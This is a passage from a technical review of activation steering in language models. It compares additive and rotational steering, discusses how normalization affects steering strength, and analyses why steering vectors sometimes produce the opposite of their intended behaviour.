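The norm mattered in the comparison between matched addition and rotation but not in the one between plain and rescaled addition. This is puzzling because both comparisons hold the direction fixed. The first token may explain the difference, though this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. If that token's activation is 50 times as long as the others, adding a vector as long as an ordinary token's activation turns it by only about 1 degree, so its attention sink should survive. Matched addition and rotation to γ = 0.7 would both turn it by about 44 degrees. If this disrupts the sink, later attention heads may write harmful output to the residual stream, and longer activations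 at the other tokens would limit the damage.

The same account would also explain why, in their results, rotation by a fixed angle led to much higher perplexity at strong settings than addition followed by rescaling, although both methods preserve the norm. Repeating the comparisons with the first token left unsteered could test this account.

### Why a longer stream helps

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm partly determines a token's representational capacity, or how much information it can usefully hold. Rotation to γ = 0.7 shrinks the stream's other content to 71 percent of its original length, and a larger norm would reduce that loss.

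The problem with this explanation is that normalization removes β before the next part of the model reads the stream. The other content makes up the same share of the normalized vector whether β is 1.0 or 1.2, so a larger β gives the next part no more information and can help only later in the model.

Alternatively, a larger norm may make the outputs of later layers relatively smaller, so they disturb the steered stream less. No source seems to propose this explanation for the β experiment, but two papers describe parts of the mechanism. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* argues that a larger norm reduces the influence of later layers, though it doesn't discuss steering. *CWM* (2026) describes a method that rescales the vectors of chosen input tokens, and notes that RMSNorm cancels such rescaling exactly. In discussing LayerNorm, it adds that the scale can still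 matter through the residual connections.

Multiplying the steered stream by β has the same effect as dividing every later layer's output by β, apart from the negligible constant ε. This is because if the stream and all later outputs were both multiplied by β, the stream would be β times as long at every later point, each normalization layer would remove the factor, and the logits would not change. With β = 1.2, every later layer's output is in effect 17 percent smaller. The same holds for Gemma, because its extra normalization layers receive the same inputs as before.

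The capacity explanation can be right only in a modified form, where the residual stream already holds content worth protecting from what later layers write. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from preserving that content and how much from weakening harmful outputs.

The results at different alignments fit the idea that the outputs of later layers become harmful under strong steering. At γ = 0.1, a larger β slightly raised perplexity and halved the task gain, as expected if those outputs were still useful. At γ = 0.7, the later layers receive activations unlike those in training, and weakening their outputs helped.

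In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva turned the stream's other content by 0.2 radians (11 degrees) while keeping the norm and the alignment fixed. Perplexity rose by 22 to 23 percent on average, and by 32 to 43 percent when they turned it towards the main directions in which activations vary. This suggests that a small disturbance can make the model's predictions much worse. However, they tested only eight combinations, and what later layers add is not an arbitrary disturbance, so the result supports the explanation only indirectly.

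The β experiment also provides some evidence against the broad version of the gain control explanation. If later layers mainly counteracted the steering vector, weakening their outputs by 17 percent should have increased the task gain. The gain rose by only 0.6 points at γ = 0.5 and 1.4 points at γ = 0.7, stayed the same at γ = 0.3, and fell at γ = 0.1. Correction by later layers is therefore an unlikely reason for weak steering in these experiments. However, the same layers also turn the vector into behaviour, so weakening them could reduce the vector's intended effect along with any correction.

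Aparin and Gaintseva steered only one layer per model, so the experiment provides no evidence about correction in the first three quarters of the layers. The result might also depend mostly on the last few layers, since the relative size of layer outputs rises again there, as Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B. An experimenter could locate the effect by keeping β at 1 and dividing only the attention outputs or only the MLP outputs by 1.2, one layer at a time.

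### Studies that favour rotation

Other experiments from 2026 found clear advantages for rotation. *Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotated activations towards truthful answers and compared this with plain addition on the TruthfulQA benchmark. The open-ended score in the table combines truthfulness with informativeness.

| Model | Test | No steering | Plain addition | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
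| Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice | 38.2 | 40.5 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open-ended | 48.2 | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Multiple choice | 39.2 | 43.2 | 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open-ended | 74.4 | 68.0 | 77.8 |

You et al. attribute the improvement to the fixed norm, but their method also has a gate. It compares each activation with the truthful direction and its opposite, leaves the activation unchanged if it already points toward the truthful direction, and otherwise sets how far to rotate it. Plain addition had no gate. Heyman and Vandeputte improved ordinary steering just by choosing the strength for each token, so the gate could account for much of the difference. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) used the same gated rotation and cautions that some of its results mix the effects of the rotation and the gate, but it did not test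 an ungated version.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the norm. Their method makes models respond more safely to harmful prompts by rotating the activation at the last prompt token by an angle that depends on the estimated risk. When they replaced the rotation with an additive update, the share of safe responses fell from 92.7 to 83.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 93.8 to 87.4 percent in Qwen3 8B and from 97.5 to 95.9 percent in Gemma 2 9B.

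A difference in angle could explain part of this loss. Rotating the activation by 45 degrees moves it along an arc 0.79 times its norm, whereas adding a perpendicular vector of that length turns it by only 38 degrees. The additive update therefore also steered less strongly, unless it reached the same final angle.

These results only partly conflict with Aparin and Gaintseva's. In their experiments, too, rotation to a set alignment achieved the highest task score, at γ = 0.5, and its main disadvantage was worse perplexity at strong settings. The method that does best on a task may not be the one that damages other text least. To test whether the norm affects either outcome, an experimenter could run You and colleagues' method once with rotation and once with matched addition, keeping the gate and the final angle at every token the same.

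## Why steering sometimes produces the opposite behaviour

Controlling the norm cannot help if the steering vector itself pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. Researchers measure this in two ways. For a single input, steering backfires if it lowers the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't. Over many inputs, it backfires if the mean effect is negative, though large gains on some inputs can hide losses on others.

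Steering can backfire without changing the model's answer. If it lowers the logit difference between the intended answer and the alternative from 4 to 3, the intended answer is still more likely. The alternative becomes more likely only when the difference falls below zero, as in a drop from 1 to −1.

### How often steering backfires

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies between inputs. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a straight line to the logit difference as a function of steering strength. A negative slope meant that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had one. Datasets that were hard to steer in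 Llama 2 7B also tended to be hard to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B (a rank correlation of 0.77), so steerability depended more on the dataset than on the model.

Braun compared Llama 2 7B steered at a strength of 1 with the unsteered model. Steering backfired on about a third of all inputs, with rates ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. A shorter paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), gives the same figures. In the six least steerable datasets, steering backfired on about half of the inputs, as one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect.

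Choosing the strength separately for each prompt doesn't seem to solve the problem. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) did this in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* and improved the logit difference on more than 77 percent of prompts. Up to 23 percent did not improve, though some of those may not have changed at all.

### What division can and cannot do

As in Mohammadpour and Franke's calculation, the logit difference m between two answers is N/S, where N is what the stream contributes and S is the final divisor. Steering adds αb to N and changes the divisor to S′:

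m = N / S

m′ = (N + αb) / S′

This leaves out anything that later layers add in response. Suppose the vector would add 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour if the divisor stayed the same, but the divisor grows by 25 percent.

| Logit difference without steering | Steered, old divisor | Steered, larger divisor |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
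| −4.0 | −3.5 | −2.8 |

Steering backfires only in the first row. With these numbers, it backfires when the unsteered difference is above 2, which is the turning point from the normalization formulas in another form. The model still prefers the intended answer, because division alone cannot reverse a preference. Where the model prefers the opposite answer, the larger divisor helps by weakening that preference.

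The one exception is LayerNorm, which adds a learned offset after dividing. This offset can contribute a constant to the logit difference. If the constant is −0.9 and the divided part is 1.0, a 25 percent larger divisor shrinks the divided part to 0.8, and the difference changes from 0.1 to −0.1. The RMSNorm in Llama 2 has no offset, so this effect cannot explain the results of Tan and colleagues or Braun in that model.

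Division is even less likely to cause the negative slopes that Tan and colleagues found. Adding a vector perpendicular to the stream lengthens the stream equally at α and −α, so the larger divisor shrinks the existing preference equally in both cases. This shrinkage bends the curve but adds nothing to the slope of a line fitted to symmetric strengths. On the direct path to the output, a perpendicular vector with positive b therefore always produces a positive slope. A negative slope on an input requires a vector that opposes the behaviour there, a vector that overlaps with the stream, or a response from later layers.

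Braun compared only one steering strength with no steering, so division could account for some of those backfires. If it did, they should occur almost entirely on inputs where the model already favoured the behaviour. No one seems to have published backfires broken down this way. The closest result is in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, where Im and Li (2025) found that difference-of-means steering often harms examples that already show the behaviour. They attribute this to the vector being built to move negative examples towards positive ones, which may not suit examples that are already positive. Selection could also contribute, since examples with high scores have more room to fall than to rise.

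Division on the direct path cannot reverse a preference by itself. A later layer could subtract more than the vector added, the vector could point the wrong way for that input, or part of the model could respond nonlinearly. In the last case, division can cause the reversal. Suppose a neuron adds nothing to the logit difference until its readout exceeds 0.9, then adds 20 times the excess, while the rest of the model favours the other answer by 1. In the earlier example of a prompt with strong support for the behaviour, steering at α = 5 lowered such a readout from 1.00 to 0.56. The neuron's contribution would then fall from 2 to 0, and the logit difference from 1 to −1. Holding the divisor at its unsteered value would prevent this reversal, but not one caused by a vector that points the wrong way.

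### Sensitive directions in the steering vector

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* reports tests of whether a small part of the steering vector causes backfires, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. The experimenters defined a loss L, which is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a token that begins the desired response, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They then calculated how the loss responds to a small change δ in the steering vector v:

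L(v + δ) ≈ L(v) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the slope of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes its curvature. The sharp directions are those in which the loss curves most. The experimenters kept only the part of the steering vector that lay along the 15 sharpest directions, rescaled it and used the result to steer. Across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, they report that the behaviour reversed on 53 to 100 percent of inputs.

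These rates probably overstate how often steering reverses behaviour. The experimenters counted an input as reversed when the probability of the target token minus that of an opposing token was negative. They call this difference a shift, but the formula does not include the unsteered model, so an input that already favoured the opposing token could count as reversed even if steering moved it toward the target. If they did subtract the unsteered value, a third token could still produce false reversals by taking probability from both tokens, which would narrow the gap between their probabilities without changing their logit difference.

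The baseline rate of reversal also seems high. Random directions, used as controls, reversed behaviour on 60 to 86 percent of inputs in most combinations, although a vector unrelated to the behaviour should lower the logit difference only about half the time. Only 17 of the 36 reversal rates for sharp directions were above 86 percent, the top of that range.

Removing the sharp part gives much better evidence. This shortens the vector by less than 3 percent and barely changes its direction (cosine similarity stays above 0.974). The table shows how often two models refused harmful requests when steered towards refusal at various layers.

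| | No steering | Full vector | Sharp part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 text-generation comparisons, which also covered sentiment and sycophancy. Some of the lost refusals may have been incoherent text rather than compliance, because the refusal tests used a strength of 5, and steering with the sharp part alone at that strength made 70 to 100 percent of outputs incoherent.

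A change in the total norm cannot explain this improvement. Even if the vector were perpendicular to the stream and equally long, shortening the vector by 3 percent would raise the gain by only about 1.5 percent. The gain could change more if the sharp part lay along an outlier dimension. But in a check on one model and layer, the sharp directions overlapped with the main directions of variation in ordinary activations about as little as random directions would.

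The main term in the curvature shows what makes a direction sharp:

α² Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J, averaged over inputs

J measures how much each logit changes when the activation changes slightly, and p contains the next-token probabilities. The term is large in directions where later layers turn a small change into a large change in the logits. The part in brackets comes from the softmax, so even a model with a linear path to its logits would have sharp directions. Sharpness therefore mainly identifies influential directions and does not show that the model resists steering.

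This term is never negative, so moving either way along a sharp direction tends to raise the loss. That could explain why reversing a harmful vector did not fully repair it. If the sign had been the only fault, the reversed vector should have worked well. For Qwen2.5 at layer 10, the reversed vector increased refusals from 44 to 68 percent, while the cleaned vector reached 98 percent. On sycophancy, the reversed vector did worse than the original in 6 of 10 cases.

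### Inconsistent training examples

A steering vector is an average, so it may suit few of the examples it was computed from. This is consistent with Braun's finding that steering tends to be more reliable when the examples agree in direction and the positive and negative examples are well separated.

The steering vector is an average of the differences between positive and negative examples, so it is also shorter when those differences point in different directions. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. The relative spread of the lengths barely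 differed between datasets, so it does not explain why steering is unreliable for some behaviours.

The vectors for unreliable behaviours were shorter, which counts against the architectural version of the gain control explanation. Braun applied each vector at its original length, so the shorter vectors should have lengthened the residual stream less. Division should then have caused fewer backfires for these behaviours, but they had more. However, Braun did not measure the divisor, and differences in the angle between the vector and the stream could also have affected it.

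Braun also built seven vectors for each behaviour, using different kinds of training prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors tended to succeed on the same datasets, but their effects on individual inputs were much less correlated, and for some pairs negatively correlated. Whether a vector backfires therefore depends on the combination of vector and input. If division were the main cause, vectors of similar length should fail on mostly the same inputs, those that already favour the behaviour. Becker and colleagues found that a vector often failed to move the logit difference in the intended direction when it had a low cosine similarity with a concept vector for the prompt.

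Steering vectors can also pick up accidental features of the training examples. Suppose a vector promotes the behaviour, which adds 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of the intended answer, but also favours answer "A" over "B" by 0.8. The total effect is +1.3 when "A" is the intended answer and −0.3 when "B" is. If each is the intended answer half the time, steering backfires on half the inputs even though its average effect is +0.5.

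Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind towards "A" or "B" and towards "Yes" or "No". The biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some datasets and very little in others. They persisted even though the training data contained equal numbers of each answer, which should have cancelled a simple preference for one token. The biases may therefore involve an interaction between the answer format and the behaviour.

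Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the geometric analysis to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which was measured as a slope, as in Tan and colleagues' work. The study then used artificial activations with a known concept direction. In these activations, the ratio closely followed how well the steering vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91) and was almost unrelated to how much the directions of different features overlapped. This supports the idea that steering fails when the training examples give a poor estimate of the direction.

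The correlation between signal-to-noise ratio and steerability in real models could partly come from vector length. A longer vector raises both the signal-to-noise ratio and, unless the experimenter rescales the vector first, the slope per unit of α. The average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector does not depend directly on length, and it predicted steerability nearly as well. But both measures predict the average slope, so they are better evidence about weak steering than about backfires.

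### Concepts without a single direction

More examples will not help if the model has no single direction for the concept. Suppose 80 percent of inputs represent a behaviour along one unit direction and 20 percent along another, 120 degrees away. The difference of means then has a component of 0.7 along the first and −0.2 along the second, so steering with it works on most inputs and backfires on the rest. If this is the cause, the inputs should form two clusters. Tan and colleagues found such clusters in some of the datasets that were hardest to steer, sometimes with one cluster on the negative side.

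*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across layers. The experimenters computed 500 difference vectors for each concept at each layer and found that steering tended to work at layers where these vectors pointed in similar directions. Where they didn't, the vectors could be noisy or the concept could have several directions, and clustering the vectors would help tell these apart.

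A model can also store a concept in a form that no added direction will change. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied each model's final normalization and output matrix to its intermediate layers and measured how often the correct token ranked first. Across 24 concepts in five models, the highest rate at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In Llama 8B, steering towards a continent raised the target token's probability by 77 percentage points, whereas steering concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 1 point.

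The information was often present where steering failed. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the output matrix recovered none of the correct answers in five groups of tasks, including arithmetic and geography, but a small trained network recovered more than 70 percent in every group. Billa concludes that the model stores these concepts nonlinearly at that depth, so steering with a difference of means has no effect.

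This is a better explanation for steering that has no effect than for steering that backfires. Billa measured changes in probability, so small changes in the logits of unlikely tokens may have gone unnoticed. Still, a normalization layer divides every concept in the stream by the same number, so it cannot easily explain why one concept steers well and another doesn't at the same layer, unless their vectors differ greatly in length or angle.

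### Vectors that detect a behaviour but suppress it

A vector that separates texts with a concept from texts without it can still steer the model in the wrong direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) built difference-of-means vectors from the outputs of single attention heads. They measured separation by AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random text without it. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUC of 0.97, yet adding more of it steadily reduced wealth-seeking, and subtracting the vector increased it.

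The researchers found three such inverted vectors for each of five concepts in each of three models. Poor separation therefore cannot explain every backfire, at least for single heads. The result doesn't show how common inversion is, because the researchers tested many heads and kept the most strongly inverted vectors.

Torop and colleagues measured how later heads that also detect the concept responded before the models generated any text. Inverted vectors generally pushed these heads towards their state when the concept is absent, while ordinary vectors pushed them towards their state when it is present. The sign of the average response correctly classified 81 percent of 90 vectors as inverted or ordinary. Division would instead have moved all readings towards zero, including those that indicated the concept was absent.

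They then used the same measurement to correct a method that steers several heads at once. Reversing the vectors that had a negative response improved the results in 27 of 30 tests, by between 0.9 and 138 percent. The wrong sign caused much of the problem here, unlike in the tests of sharp directions.

One possible cause is that some heads suppress a concept when they detect it, as copy-suppression heads do with repeated words. Such a head is most active when the concept is present, so its output separates text with the concept from text without it very well. Adding more of that output would suppress the concept. Torop and colleagues did not test this, and they treat the response of later heads as a sign of inversion rather than its cause.

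If this is right, ordinary steering vectors may have the same problem. A difference of means in the residual stream includes the contributions of any suppressing heads in earlier layers, and these could oppose the rest of the vector even when the vector works on average. An experimenter could subtract the contributions of inverted heads from the vector and check whether steering backfires less often.

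### How the predictions differ

| Cause | Where backfires should occur | Effect of reversing the vector's sign | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger divisor | Inputs that already favour the behaviour | A perpendicular vector enlarges the divisor just as much | Shrinks towards zero |
| Softmax competition | Tokens that lose to stronger tokens | Different tokens win | None is needed |
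| Sharp directions | Wherever the vector contains them, most visibly in long text | Repairs little | Large and erratic |
| Inconsistent examples or several directions | Inputs that differ from the average example | Helps those inputs and harms the others | Can change sign |
| Inverted vector | Most inputs | Repairs most of the effect | Can change sign |

Inconsistent training examples and multiple directions best explain the backfires in multiple-choice tests. Those backfires appear in logit differences, so softmax competition cannot cause them. They also vary with the vector even when the behaviour and the input stay the same. Sharp directions seem more important in generated text, where removing a small part of the vector restored the intended behaviour. Inverted vectors explain why a well-separated direction can fail on average. Overcorrection by later layers could also reverse an effect,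 but the experiments on correction between layers did not test this under steering.

Division probably accounts for some of the smaller drops on inputs that already favour the behaviour, and it can make other failures worse. If the logit difference starts at 4, a poorly matched vector lowers it by 0.3, and the divisor then grows by 25 percent, the result is 2.96. The vector's direction caused 0.3 of the drop, and division caused the other 0.74. If the logit difference had started at 0.2, the same vector would have reversed the preference, and division would only have moved the result from −0.10 to −0.08.

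Researchers could apply this calculation to the inputs on which steering backfired in existing experiments. If N itself fell for an input, they could freeze the outputs of the later layers to find out whether the vector pointed the wrong way for that input or those layers added something that opposed the behaviour.
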